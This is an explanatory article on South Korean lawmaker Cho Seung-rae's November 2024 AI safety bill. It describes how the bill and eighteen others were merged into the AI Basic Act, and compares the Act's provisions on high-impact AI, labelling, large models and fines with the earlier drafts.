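# Cho Seung-rae's 2024 AI bill in South Korea's National Assembly

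## The bill, its sponsor and the merger of nineteen AI bills

Cho Seung-rae, a member of South Korea's National Assembly for the opposition Democratic Party, filed the Bill on Establishing a Foundation for the Safety and Trust of Artificial Intelligence (인공지능의 안전 및 신뢰 기반 조성에 관한 법률안) on 18 November 2024, together with Lee In-sun of the People Power Party, the conservative party then in government. The Assembly never voted on the bill separately. Its Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee merged the bill with eighteen other AI bills into a single text, which the Assembly passed on 26 December 2024. That text is now the AI Basic Act, officially a law on the development of AI and the establishment of a foundation of trust. It took effect on 22 January 2026.

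A weekly digest of new legislation by Shin & Kim (2024), a Seoul law firm, gives the bill's title, date and sponsors. Cho and Lee lead the eleven sponsors, one more than the ten that a member's bill needs. The sponsors said that AI had spread from everyday fields such as transport, medicine and welfare to specialist work such as solving hard scientific problems, and that they expected it to improve people's lives and the country's competitiveness. They also pointed to worries about risks in how people develop and use it. The bill would therefore lay down basic rules for safe and trustworthy AI, and set up a system to regulate AI that might seriously affect people's health, safety, or rights and obligations.

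The firm's digest lists the main articles of some other bills from the same week, but for Cho's bill it gives no articles, no bill number and no sponsors beyond the two leads. The bill's provisions on any particular subject are therefore unconfirmed. They cannot be inferred from the Act's wording, because the committee had eighteen other bills to draw on and could also write its own clauses.

### Cho Seung-rae and the earlier AI bills

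Cho represents Yuseong-gu Gap in Daejeon, a district with many public research institutes, and was in his third term when he filed the bill. In the previous Assembly he was the Democratic Party's lead member on the Science and ICT Committee, where he worked on the 2021 law that stopped app stores from forcing developers to use the stores' own payment systems. By autumn 2024 he was the party's chief spokesperson.

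Cho Seung-rae is easy to confuse with Jo In-cheol, a member of the same party who sponsored another of the nineteen bills. The two share a surname in Korean, and Jo's name also appears in English as Cho In-cheol. Jo represents Gwangju's Seo-gu Gap district, according to Herald Business' *'Our Children's AI Safety Package Act' introduced in National Assembly*, a report on his later bills about children and AI.

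The 21st National Assembly passed none of the nine AI bills before it, and all nine lapsed when its term ended on 29 May 2024. Members of the 22nd Assembly, elected in 2024, began filing new ones almost at once. By 28 October, before Cho filed his, there were eleven, according to *Latest Legislative Trends in Korea Regarding AI*, a survey by Lee & Ko, another Korean law firm. The survey found that the new bills' basic structure had changed little from that of the lapsed ones.

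### How nineteen bills became one

A bill proposed by a member of South Korea's National Assembly goes first to the standing committee responsible for its subject, and usually then to a subcommittee that reviews the text. When several bills address the same subject, the committee can write its own version, called a committee alternative, and submit it to the full Assembly in the committee's name. The original bills then go no further, and the Assembly records them as discarded because the alternative has incorporated them. It uses this label regardless of how much of a bill's text, if any, appears in the alternative.

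Cho's bill arrived very late in this process. The National Assembly Act lets a new bill join late. After consulting the parties' lead members, a committee chair can send it straight to a subcommittee that is already reviewing a related bill.

The Science and ICT Committee held its public hearing on 24 September, eight weeks before Cho filed his bill, so the witnesses could not have been commenting on his text. Lee & Ko date the hearing to 25 September, but The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* (2024) puts it on a Tuesday, which was the 24th. Experts argued over whether the law should put promotion or regulation first. Bae Kyung-hoon of LG's AI research institute, who became science minister the following year, favored a minimal set of standards.

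The subcommittee approved a merged text in November, and the full committee approved it on 26 November, eight days after Cho filed his bill. The nineteen merged bills include one that Chung Hee-yong of the People Power Party filed on the same day as Cho, but not one that Seong Il-jong of the same party filed on 20 November, so the list seems to have closed within a day or two of Cho's filing.

The alternative went from the Science and ICT Committee to the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which checks a bill's structure, wording and fit with other laws. That committee passed it on 17 December. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reports disagreement in the committee over the law's scope and over copyright in AI data, and objections to a clause on fact-finding by the science ministry. The alternative had added that clause to the material it took from the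 original bills.

On 26 December the Assembly passed the Act by 260 votes out of 264, less than two weeks after it impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol over his declaration of martial law. The two main parties agreed on very little at the time. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2024), which administers the Act, said that day that it expected a Cabinet resolution early in the new year and then a one-year grace period before the law applied.

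### The list of nineteen

Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a client note on the Act's passage, sorts the nineteen bills by party: five from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition, and two that it marks as joint between the two sides. Set against the eleven bills pending at the end of October, the list divides like this:

| Group | Sponsors of bills pending at the end of October 2024 | Sponsors of bills added in November |
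|---|---|---|
| People Power Party (5) | Ahn Cheol-soo, Jeong Jeom-sig, Kim Sung-won, Bae Jun-young | Chung Hee-yong |
| Opposition (12) | Jo In-cheol, Min Hyung-bae, Kwon Chil-seung, Han Min-soo, Hwang Hee, Lee Hoon-gi, Kim Woo-young | Lee Jeong-heon, Hwang Jung-a, Lee Hae-min, Chung Dong-young, Choi Min-hee |
| Joint (2) | none | Cho Seung-rae and Lee In-sun |

"Opposition" here is slightly wider than the Democratic Party, since Lee Hae-min belonged to the smaller Rebuilding Korea Party.

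The bill of 18 November was "joint" because Cho and Lee were both lead sponsors. A member's bill ordinarily names one lead sponsor, but the National Assembly Act allows more than one when members of different parliamentary groups file together. This was not rare, and the previous week's digest from Shin & Kim (2024) lists a local tax bill filed the same way by Wi Seong-gon of the Democratic Party and Bae Jun-young of the People Power Party. Joint filing shows at least that two members from opposing parties sponsored the same text, but not that either party had adopted it as policy. Without the other nine names, it is impossible to tell how much support the bill had on each side.

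The second joint bill is harder to identify. The client note credits two bills to Cho and Lee but gives neither title, and the firm's digests for 11–24 November, which cover only a selection of new bills, include only one of them. Cho and Lee may have put safety and trust in one bill and something else in the other, but that is a guess. Here, "Cho's bill" means the bill of 18 November.

### Promotion against safety?

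Cho's bill only partly fits the contrast that press accounts of the Korean debate often drew between a ruling party that wanted to promote the AI industry and an opposition that wanted to make AI safe. Its title mentions safety and trust but not industry, while Chung Hee-yong's bill of the same day was on fostering and developing the AI industry. The stated reasons for Chung's bill were that AI should be treated as a strategic national industry and that no single body was in charge of AI policy. But Cho's co-lead came from the ruling party, which weakens the contrast, and the other bills weaken it further.

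Their titles are a rough but revealing guide. Jo In-cheol of the Democratic Party and Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party filed bills with the same title, on fostering the AI industry and securing trust, and the bills' numbers are only two apart. All three opposition bills that Shin & Kim recorded for 11–17 November mentioned promoting the industry in their titles. One was by Choi Min-hee, who chaired the Science and ICT Committee. Another, by Chung Dong-young, was solely on promoting the AI industry.

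The contents of the bills are a better test. Minbyun's digital information committee, People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy and two digital-rights groups (2024) compared the eleven pending bills clause by clause in a joint opinion submitted on 31 October. These groups wanted much stricter rules than any of the bills offered, so they had no reason to favour either party. They concluded that most of the bills leaned towards fostering the industry. Eight of the eleven, three from the ruling party and five from the opposition, defined AI in "high-risk areas" in much the same way and put similar duties on the businesses involved. Two bills, one by Kim Sung-won and the other by Kim Woo-young, a Democrat, kept a principle of allowing new technology first and regulating it afterwards, which the previous Assembly had dropped from its own text after protests from civil society.

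Some of the safety provisions came from two members of the ruling People Power Party, Ahn Cheol-soo and Jeong Jeom-sig. Of the eleven bills, only theirs provided for an AI Safety Institute, a public body to study AI's safety risks. Only Jeong's set risk-management duties for generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other output) trained above a certain scale.

The contrast does have some basis, however. The two bills that went furthest in restricting AI or protecting people from it were both Democratic. Kwon Chil-seung's was the only bill to ban some kinds of AI outright, although it left a later decree to specify which, and only Hwang Hee's gave users rights of their own, such as a right to an explanation and a right to object. But the opposition had no common strict position, and most of its members' bills were close to the ruling party's. The law passed in December with 260 of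 264 votes, which would be very unlikely if one camp had forced it on the other.

The civil-society groups finished comparing the eleven bills eighteen days before Cho filed his, so it is unknown how his bill compared with them on any of these points.

### What "the government draft" can mean

The Korean government can introduce bills in its own name, but members of the National Assembly introduced all nineteen of the merged bills. Accounts of the Act that refer to a government draft must therefore be using the term loosely, and it could mean a few different things.

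One is the bill that Jeong Jeom-sig filed in June 2024 as the People Power Party's common position. A ruling party's bill often follows the government's wishes closely, and Korean ministries sometimes have a friendly member file a text for them, since a members' bill avoids the notice and review stages that a government bill must go through. Jeong's bill was titled as a bill on the development of AI and the establishment of a foundation of trust, and the Act's Korean title differs from it by little more than the word for "basic". The civil-society groups had focused their first opinion, in July, on this bill. Still, the similar titles are weak evidence about who wrote what, and do not establish that the ministry drafted Jeong's bill or that the committee used it as the base for the alternative.

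Ministries also bring their own wording to subcommittee meetings, where officials answer questions about each clause. Such a text could reasonably be called a government draft, but it would have no bill number and would not be among the nineteen bills. The subcommittee's minutes are the place to look for one.

The safest comparison for Cho's bill is the science ministry's public position, though part of the evidence for that position comes from its opponents. According to the civil-society groups, the ministry held that Korea was at an early stage of adopting AI and should keep regulation to a minimum, and that penalties for companies would first need a social consensus. The groups thought this was an evasion and asked why the rest of the law needed no such consensus. They also objected that all eleven bills assumed the ministry would be in charge, because they thought it had shown little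 interest or expertise in safety and human rights.

The ministry's conduct in December is consistent with that account. The Asia Business Daily reports that when members of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee raised the law's scope and the copyright question, the ministry answered that follow-up legislation could deal with them. It wanted a law passed quickly and was content to settle the difficult parts later. Most of the bills, whichever party they came from, also left details for later. Lee & Ko observed that they stated duties in general terms and left the specifics to decrees and guidelines.

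## Support for the AI industry and provisions on AI safety

Lee & Ko found that the AI bills members of the new Assembly had filed by late October 2024 differed in detail but had similar provisions on industry support. These covered developing AI technology, setting technical standards, supplying training data, helping companies adopt AI, encouraging start-ups and combining AI with other industries. The Act later included an article on each of these six subjects.

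It is unconfirmed whether Cho's bill included measures to support the AI industry, created a safety body or put a separate duty on very large AI models. Its sponsors' stated aims suggest that it centred on safety, but they do not rule out support for industry. Jeong Jeom-sig's bill for the People Power Party included both safety provisions and support for industry.

### Shared wording and real differences

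Much of the drafts' wording was the same too. Nine of the eleven bills that the civil-society groups compared in October had the same two basic principles: AI should be safe and reliable and improve people's lives, and the state should respect creativity and make AI safe to use. The exceptions were two Democratic bills, by Kwon Chil-seung and Hwang Hee. Only those two and a bill by Ahn Cheol-soo of the ruling party had principles on non-discrimination and transparency.

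The People Power Party presented AI as an industrial subject. On 17 June 2024 it submitted, as party policy, four bills to promote future industries, including AI and biotechnology, according to The Asia Business Daily's *The Democratic Party Proposes Party Bill to Foster Future Industries* (the English headline gives the wrong party). But both parties produced some of the strongest proposals for promoting AI. Jo In-cheol, a Democrat, wanted to exempt companies from existing rules so that they could test AI, and the civil-society groups objected that another information technology law already offered such exemptions. The article headings in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English version of the Act (2025) include neither these exemptions nor the allow-first principle from Kim Sung-won's and Kim Woo-young's bills.

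The drafts differed more over which public bodies to create, though again not along party lines:

| Body | Bills pending in October 2024 that provided for it | The Act |
|---|---|---|
| AI committee under the president | Ahn, Jeong (People Power Party); Jo In-cheol, Lee Hoon-gi, Kim Woo-young (Democratic Party) | Article 7 |
| AI committee under the prime minister | Kim Sung-won, Bae Jun-young (People Power Party); Min Hyung-bae, Kwon, Han Min-soo (Democratic Party) | No |
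| AI Safety Institute | Ahn, Jeong | Article 12 |
| AI promotion association | Ahn, Kim Sung-won, Jo In-cheol | Article 26 |

On this point the Act is closer to Ahn's bill than to Jeong's, although the Act's title closely resembles that of Jeong's bill. Ahn's bill had all three bodies that the Act adopted, and its association had the same Korean name. Jeong's had no association. The Act also provides for an AI Policy Center, the name used in Bae's and Lee Hoon-gi's bills, while Jeong's and Ahn's called for a "National AI Center".

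The civil-society groups had opposed the association, which they expected to become a business lobby. They argued that if it needed public money, the money would be better spent teaching people about AI and their rights.

### The national plan and the committee that steers it

Under Article 6, the science minister must draw up a national AI plan every three years. The plan must cover general policy direction, skilled workers, investment and the spread of AI ethics. It must also cover fairness, transparency, accountability and safety, according to a summary of the Act by the Vietnamese law journal Pháp luật và Phát triển.

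The National AI Committee reviews and approves the plan. Shin & Kim note that the president chairs it and that members from outside government must form a majority. The president's role matters because AI policy crosses many ministries, and the science ministry cannot give the others orders. Half of the ten drafts with such a committee would have put it under the prime minister, but the president's version had already started on 26 September 2024, under a presidential decree, before the Science and ICT Committee merged the bills. Because the committee is now written into the Act, a later government cannot abolish it by decree and would need the Assembly to change the law.

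The committee relaunched in September 2025 as the National AI Strategy Committee, and the Assembly wrote that name into the Act with an amendment passed on 31 December 2025. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* reports that the amendment also enlarged the committee's membership and mandate. The government promulgated the amendment on 20 January 2026, two days before the Act took effect.

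The committee and the science ministry published the first plan, *Korea AI Action Plan* (2026), in February 2026. It runs to 2028 and aims to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. The committee drafted it over three months and about a hundred meetings. Its twelve areas include computing infrastructure, new AI technology, skilled workers, Korean AI models, regulatory reform, defence, culture and the use of AI in industry and public services. Some of the areas may well include safety measures, but none has safety in its title, which shows that safety is not the government's main interest.

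### What the government must do and what it may do

Apart from the plan, the Act requires the government to pursue policies to promote training data (Article 15) and AI data centres (Article 25), and to give small and medium-sized firms priority in its support (Article 17). The government may, but need not, support research and development (Article 13), run projects on technical standards (Article 14), help companies and public bodies adopt AI (Article 16) and support start-ups (Article 18). Article 21 covers skills, and CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation, highlights the Act's incentives for foreign AI experts.

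In practice, the difference between "must" and "may" is fairly small. A duty to pursue policies on data centres comes with no budget or target, so a government could meet it with a very modest programme. The duty to produce a three-yearly plan is easier to check, because one only has to see whether the plan exists.

The civil-society groups doubted that Korea needed new promotion clauses. An older law, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, already let the government support new technology, and the science ministry had set aside about 900 billion won for AI and digital innovation in 2025. Assembly members were also using other laws to help the industry. In mid-November, Shin & Kim recorded a tax bill from Jo In-cheol that would add AI to the country's "national strategic technologies", which qualify for tax credits for research and investment.

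These objections have some merit, because much of this support could have gone ahead without the Act. The Act adds a single framework and a legal basis that officials can cite when they request funding.

### The AI Safety Institute

Ahn's and Jeong's bills date from the first weeks of the new Assembly, shortly after South Korea hosted an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Lee & Ko link the bills' proposed safety institute to that summit and to the one Britain held at Bletchley Park in 2023, after which several countries, including the United States, set up institutes. At the Seoul summit, governments announced their intention to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and a national institute would give South Korea a body to take part in that work.

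By late October the science ministry had announced that it would open an AI safety institute the next month, and it did so on 27 November, the day after the Science and ICT Committee approved the merged text. The committee was therefore deciding only whether to write an already planned institute into law. This was also one of the few proposals that the civil-society groups supported.

Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists the institute's tasks under the Act as defining and analysing safety risks and researching evaluation methods, safety technology and standards. Article 12 gives the institute a defined role and lets the government fund it, which makes the institute harder for a later minister to redirect or quietly close. The protection is limited because, under the article, the science minister "may" operate an institute but has no duty to keep one.

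Companies covered by the Act's rules on very large models report to the science minister, who also investigates suspected breaches. The institute is not a regulator, but it can supply the technical knowledge for the ministry's decisions.

Jo In-cheol's bill had an article on emergency stops for AI products. The civil-society groups agreed that such a function was needed, but wanted it to be a duty for companies that provide high-risk AI.

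### The duty on very large models

Jeong's bill would have imposed a separate safety duty on providers of generative AI trained with more computation than a threshold to be set later by decree. They would have had to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. Because the duty depended on training computation, it could have applied to a general chatbot not designed for medicine, transport or any other sensitive field.

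Kim Woo-young's bill instead covered high-risk "general-purpose foundation models", meaning models that others can adapt to many uses. It required companies to report on training data, safety test results and cybersecurity measures. The civil-society groups liked this wider category. They pointed out that a general-purpose model can also make predictions or decisions, so a rule limited to generative AI might not cover some important uses.

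Article 32 of the Act shares features with both. The measures it requires are very close to Jeong's, but it applies to AI systems above the threshold whether or not they are generative, and companies must submit the results to the science minister. According to Shin & Kim, a breach of Article 32 does not itself lead to a fine. The minister can order a company to stop or correct the breach, and a company that disobeys faces a fine of up to 30 million won, which is trivial for any business able to train a model of this size.

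The Act's enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs during training. A system must also meet conditions in a ministry notice on how advanced and how risky it is.

A common way to estimate training computation is to multiply a model's parameters (the numbers it adjusts as it learns) by the tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data, and then by six. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

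6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is just under 40% of the threshold, so the duty would not apply. A model of this type trained on the same data would need about 1.07 trillion parameters to reach the threshold.

The threshold is simple, but computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. *Directions between Innovation and Regulation under the AI Basic Act* (Jeon Su-bong, 2025), a report for the Korean free-market think tank Center for Free Enterprise, cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a high-performing model built at low cost. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which puts it at about 3% of the threshold by the same formula. As training methods improve, a fixed threshold will miss more models whose abilities once required far more computation.

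### Should one law both promote and regulate AI?

The Act combines a national strategy, support for industry and rules for companies. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, calls South Korea the first country to do this in one law. It argues that the combination gives the government a powerful tool, but that blunt rules could undermine the rest. It praises the promotion clauses and criticises the computation threshold. Some in the industry had made a similar case before the Act passed. In September 2024, a company representative named Baek called for a law centred on promotion and said that regulation should target misuse rather than the technology itself, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Special Measures Needed Such as Personal Data Regulation Sandbox*.

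By contrast, the civil-society groups distrusted the science ministry on safety, so they wanted an independent authority to enforce the law and handle complaints.

Kwon Chil-seung, a former minister for small businesses and start-ups, argued in The Asia Business Daily's *Kwon Chil-seung, Democratic Party Lawmaker Who Proposed the 'AI Basic Act'* that AI needed support together with rules in the public interest, and that a framework law could set the general terms while later laws dealt with particular industries. Jeon found that companies welcomed both the prospect of more support and the greater certainty of legal standards, though they feared that the definition of high-impact AI was too vague.

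This is a good response to ITIF, since companies making long-term investments need to know the rules as well as the subsidies. But it does not address the civil-society groups' main complaint, which was about who would enforce the law. The Assembly could have kept everything in one Act and still given enforcement to an independent body.

The text the committee agreed on gives their worry some support. It kept support for research and development but left out a ban on certain kinds of AI after the industry complained of excessive regulation, as The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill* reported in November 2024. In *Significance, Contents, and Limitations of the Korean Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence*, Yang Seung-yeop (2025) of the Korea Labor Institute also concluded that the Act both protects rights and promotes industry but leans towards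 promotion.

Later changes have also mostly supported the industry. The Science and ICT Committee scheduled a hearing for 9 December 2025 on five more bills to promote the industry, according to MLex's *Public hearing set for South Korea's proposed AI promotion laws* (2025). The amendment passed that month added three articles to the Act, all in the chapter on technology and industry. In the updated English version from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), one covers support for the cost of using AI products and services, and the other two cover research institutes. The article on the AI Safety Institute kept its place and title.

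## High-impact AI, labelling and the duties of companies

Most of the Act's duties for companies concern generative AI or high-impact AI. High-impact AI means systems in listed fields that may seriously affect or endanger life, bodily safety or basic rights. The sponsors of Cho's bill described a similar target in their statement of reasons, but that description is not a legal definition. It is unconfirmed what the bill called such systems, whether it listed any fields, and what it required of companies, including on labelling and penalties. This section therefore compares the Act with the eleven bills pending in October 2024.

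### Which systems count as high-impact

The eight bills with similar definitions of AI in "high-risk areas" shared nearly the same list of areas, which the civil-society groups set out. The list covered energy, drinking water, healthcare, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, biometric data in criminal investigations, decisions by public bodies that affect citizens, and judgements that seriously affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan decisions. A presidential decree could add more. Cho's sponsors also used the phrase "rights and obligations", so they may have had hiring and lending in mind, but the phrase is too common in Korean law to prove it.

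The three People Power Party bills among the eight, by Ahn Cheol-soo, Jeong Jeom-sig and Bae Jun-young, differed little from the Democratic ones. Ahn's was slightly wider because it also covered biometric data outside police work. The two bills that differed most were both Democratic. Hwang Hee's list included immigration, asylum and criminal prosecution, while Kwon Chil-seung's bill had no list and left the matter to a decree.

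Hwang's and Kwon's bills also used the term "high-risk AI" instead of AI in high-risk areas, and the civil-society groups preferred it. A definition based on areas could cover a program that plans a hospital's cleaning rota, for example, even though it endangers nobody. The Act largely meets this objection because a high-impact system must both belong to a listed field and be capable of a serious effect.

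The Act's list of fields is close to that of the eight bills, but adds the evaluation of pupils from kindergarten to secondary school. The groups had asked for education to be on the list. They had also asked for emotion recognition, elections, court decisions and remote biometric identification, none of which the Act names. The government can add fields by decree, but this only partly answers the complaint about narrow scope, since a government that wants light regulation has little reason to do so.

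### The ban in Kwon's bill

Kwon's bill was the only one of the eleven to include a ban. The ban covered AI that seriously infringes or threatens human dignity and values, or human peace and safety, according to the definition Lee & Ko quote. After a review by the National AI Committee, people could still use banned AI to find crime victims and missing children, to prevent terrorist attacks or imminent threats to life, to answer requests from investigators, and to catch criminals.

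The civil-society groups welcomed the ban but criticised Kwon for writing broad exceptions into the law while leaving the prohibited types to a decree. They preferred the European Union's AI Act, which names the banned practices and attaches narrow exceptions to each. Its bans cover social scoring and building face-recognition databases from pictures scraped off the internet, as the American company Clearview AI has done.

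The Act contains no ban. Opponents of one argued that AI was at too early a stage to need it. The groups replied that a later ban would be harder to pass, because companies that had already built such systems would fight it, and that letting companies invest in products the state might prohibit would not help industry. This is a good argument for banning practices that already exist, such as Clearview's, but a weaker defence of Kwon's text, which would have left companies unsure what was banned until the decree appeared.

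### A test case: software that screens CVs

Suppose a company sells software that scores job applicants' CVs. Ten of the eleven bills, all except Kwon's, listed hiring, and so does the Act. The second half of the definition is harder to apply. The software plainly has a serious effect if employers reject every applicant below a certain score without reading the CV. But if a recruiter reads every CV and uses the scores only to decide the order, the seller could reasonably argue that the software has no serious effect.

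The Act's duties fall on AI operators, which it divides into developers, which develop and provide AI, and deployers, which use a developer's AI to offer a product or service. Shin & Kim give Naver and OpenAI as examples of developers, and Wrtn Technologies, which runs a writing service on AI models, as a possible deployer. Anyone who only receives an AI product or service is a user and has no duties. A company can have several roles. Shin & Kim give the example of a firm that builds its own generative AI and uses it to offer loan screening, which makes it both a developer and a deployer, and a provider of both generative and high-impact AI.

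In the CV case, the company that built the underlying model is the developer and the company selling the screening service is the deployer. The employer is most likely just a user. The seller must therefore tell the employer that the service runs on AI, but the Act does not require anyone to tell the applicant, who is neither an operator nor a user.

The civil-society groups had warned about this before the committee merged the bills. They asked whether a hospital that uses AI to diagnose patients was a business with duties or a user in need of protection. Jeong's bill left this unclear because it defined an AI operator as anyone engaged in economic activity related to the AI industry. The bills by Ahn, Kwon and Hwang separated developers from deployers, as the Act now does. Only Kim Woo-young's bill had a category for anyone who runs an AI system for their own work, which would have included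 the hospital and the employer. The groups supported that definition, though they noted that it overlapped with the bill's definition of a user.

Yang points out that another law, Korea's Personal Information Protection Act, gives people rights to consent and to information where AI is concerned. The applicant can ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision and, in some cases, refuse it. These rights help little if a recruiter makes the final decision but nearly always follows the score.

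### From checking the system to assessing its effects

| Duty | Bills pending in October 2024 | The Act | If a company does not comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a system is high-impact | Many let companies ask the science minister, and some made this compulsory | The company must check, and may ask the minister | No fine |
| Tell users in advance | Common to most bills | Required | Fine |
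| Manage risks, explain results, protect users, provide human oversight, keep records | Eight bills, without penalties | Required | Order to comply, then a fine for disobeying it |
| Assess effects on basic rights | Lee Hoon-gi's bill, as a duty to try | A duty to try | No fine |
| Mark the output of generative AI | Six bills | Required | Order to comply, then a fine for disobeying it |

The seller of the CV software would first check whether the service is high-impact. If unsure, the seller can send the science ministry a description of the service and ask for a ruling. Because this request is optional, the ministry doesn't have to review every product, but a company can also decide in its own favour and faces no fine if it is wrong.

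If the service is high-impact, the seller must tell its customers so in advance. It can do this in the contract, the manual, the terms of use or on the screen. It must also meet the requirements of Article 34, which has the same six items as Article 28 of Jeong's bill: a plan for managing risks, a way of explaining results, measures to protect users, human oversight, documentation, and anything else the National AI Committee decides. Seven other bills had much the same list, so the committee may not have copied it from Jeong's.

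The explanation must cover the AI's final result, the main criteria behind it and an outline of the training data, but only as far as is technically possible. This limit makes the duty weakest for the systems that are hardest to understand. The CV company, for example, may be able to say that its software considers experience and qualifications, but not why one applicant scored 62 and another 71. The civil-society groups objected to the limit when it appeared in the bills, and asked who would be responsible when someone used an AI system that nobody could explain to make an important decision.

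The enforcement decree gives more detail on the other items. The company must keep its documents for five years. On its website or at its place of business, it must also publish the main points of its plans for managing risk, explaining results and protecting users. The published information must include the name and contact details of the people who oversee the system, but may leave out trade secrets. A job applicant could look this information up, but would first have to know which company's software the employer had used.

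Hwang's bill assigned duties more precisely. Developers would have had to assess risks, keep records at each stage of development, strengthen cybersecurity and disclose how their algorithms worked. Deployers would have had to monitor their systems continuously and explain serious dangers to users. The civil-society groups liked this division, but they also wanted companies to check whether their training data was suitable. This matters a great deal for CV-screening software, since a model trained on a firm's past hiring decisions can easily learn the firm's prejudices.

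The duty to assess effects on basic rights is the weakest, because companies need only try to carry out an assessment. The groups had criticised the same wording in Lee Hoon-gi's bill and cited the National Human Rights Commission, which had recommended making assessments compulsory. The Act instead offers an incentive by requiring public bodies that buy high-impact AI to give preference to products that have been assessed. That could motivate a company selling CV software to ministries, but a company with only private customers gains nothing from it.

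### Labelling generated content

Six of the eleven bills, three from each main party, required companies to tell users about generative AI and to label what it produced. The Act includes both rules and a stricter one for realistic fakes.

For ordinary output, a company can use either a label that people can see or hear, or a watermark that only a machine can read. Artificial sound, images or video that people could mistake for the real thing must have a label that users can clearly recognise. A company is exempt from some or all of the notice and labelling rules if it is obvious that a product uses AI, or if the company uses the AI only for internal work.

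If someone uses an AI video generator to fake a video of a politician accepting a bribe, the company that provides the generator must make sure viewers can tell the video is artificial, and an invisible watermark is not enough. But the person who makes the video and posts it online is a user, so the Act does not punish them for cropping out the label. Other laws may apply, such as the election law, which bans deepfake campaign videos in the 90 days before a vote.

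A colour-corrected photograph is at the other extreme. The Act does not apply if an ordinary program adjusts the colours, but if a generative AI tool does it, the result is arguably AI output and needs a label. An invisible watermark would be enough. The stricter rule probably does not apply, since the scene in the photograph is real. A label saying that AI generated the picture could still mislead people more than no label.

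Kim Woo-young proposed an amendment in July 2026 to deal with such cases. It would exempt simple editing from the labelling rule, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Simple Editing Exempt from AI Labeling Obligation*. This is consistent with his 2024 bill, which had no labelling rule for generative AI. The exemption makes sense for colour correction, but its value depends on how the law defines "simple", since a single click can remove a bystander from a holiday photograph or a weapon from a news photograph.

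Jo In-cheol introduced two other bills in June 2026. Herald Business reports that they would strengthen AI services' obligations towards children and teenagers, in response to worries about harmful conversations with chatbots.

The distinction between operators and users also matters for labelling. In May 2025 the National Assembly Research Service told Kang Yu-jung, a Democratic member, that games using generative AI would probably count as AI products, according to Shin & Kim's *생성형 AI를 활용한 게임이 AI기본법상의 ‘인공지능제품’에 해당하는지에 관한 국회 입법조사처 의견* (2025). Game companies would then have to notify players and label AI content. The science ministry's later transparency guideline treats a company that only uses AI output to make its own content as a user, with OpenAI's video generator Sora as an example. On that reading, a studio that makes backgrounds with an image generator has no duties, but one whose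 game generates character dialogue during play probably does.

### Investigations and fines

Under the Act, companies can be fined up to 30 million won (about 20,000 US dollars) for failing to give advance notice, failing to appoint a domestic agent, or disobeying the science minister's order to stop or correct a breach. A company that leaves a label off its output is therefore not fined if it corrects the problem when ordered to. According to Shin & Kim, the minister can investigate possible breaches of the labelling rules and Article 34 if the ministry suspects one or receives a report or complaint.

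A foreign company with no office in Korea needs a domestic agent if it had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year, AI service revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of at least a million Korean users a day over the last three months of that year. A smaller one also needs an agent if it has been fined for disobeying an order.

These penalties are weak but stronger than those in the October 2024 bills. None of the eleven bills set penalties for companies that neglected their duties on high-risk AI. The bills by Jo In-cheol, Han Min-soo and Kim Woo-young let the minister recommend that a company comply, and Kwon's set penalties only for violating its ban. The civil-society groups argued that without penalties, companies would feel no pressure to act.

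The fine is very small by international standards. Under the European Union's rules on high-risk AI, a company can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of 1 trillion won, that would be 30 billion won, a thousand times the Korean maximum. A large company might worry more about bad publicity from an order than about the fine.

When the Act took effect in January 2026, the ministry announced a grace period for investigations and fines that will last until at least 22 January 2027. During this period, the ministry will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as a death or a serious violation of human rights. The duties already apply, and the ministry has opened a help desk for companies unsure how to meet them.

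### Objections to the remedies and the ministry's powers

The civil-society groups' broadest complaint was that nearly all the bills left out the people AI affects. Hwang's bill was the exception. Besides the rights to an explanation and to object, it let users request documents about a high-impact decision and ask for an order if the company refused, and it provided for a committee to mediate disputes. The Act has a general principle that affected people should be able to get a meaningful explanation, and anyone can complain to the ministry. But a complaint can lead only to an order against the company. A rejected job applicant, for example, would have to turn to other laws for a second review or compensation.

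Industry groups complained that the rules were too vague. CCIA (2025), an American trade association for technology companies, argued in its comments on the draft enforcement decree that the term "AI operator" was too broad and that the government applied it inconsistently. It wanted the decree to separate the duties of companies that build AI from those of companies that put it into their own services, and to limit "user" to the person who finally receives the product. The civil-society groups had criticised the same definitions a year earlier, but because they feared that unclear roles would let companies escape responsibility.

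The ministry responded mainly by publishing five guidelines, which cover transparency, safety, identifying high-impact AI, the duties that come with it, and impact assessments. They help with common cases, such as a film-maker who uses Sora. But guidelines are easier to change than a law, which is useful when technology moves quickly but less useful for a company that has designed a product around the current version.

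Companies also have some reason to worry about the power to investigate, since a rival's complaint could be enough to start an investigation. The power had already drawn objections in the Legislation and Judiciary Committee. Without it, however, most of the duties would be nearly impossible to enforce, because the minister could not find out whether a company had made a risk plan or kept its records. The grace period reduces the worry for now but leaves the power unchanged. A narrower clause could have required some evidence of a breach before an investigation began.

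ITIF argues more fundamentally that labelling and the high-impact category create paperwork without making companies accountable. The civil-society groups also doubted that the duties in the bills would have much effect, but they wanted more specific requirements with penalties attached, while ITIF favours fewer requirements. The CV software example supports their shared doubt. The seller could write every plan, keep every document for five years and name a person in charge of oversight, and the software could still mark women down, because Article 34 sets no standard for how accurate or fair the scores must be.
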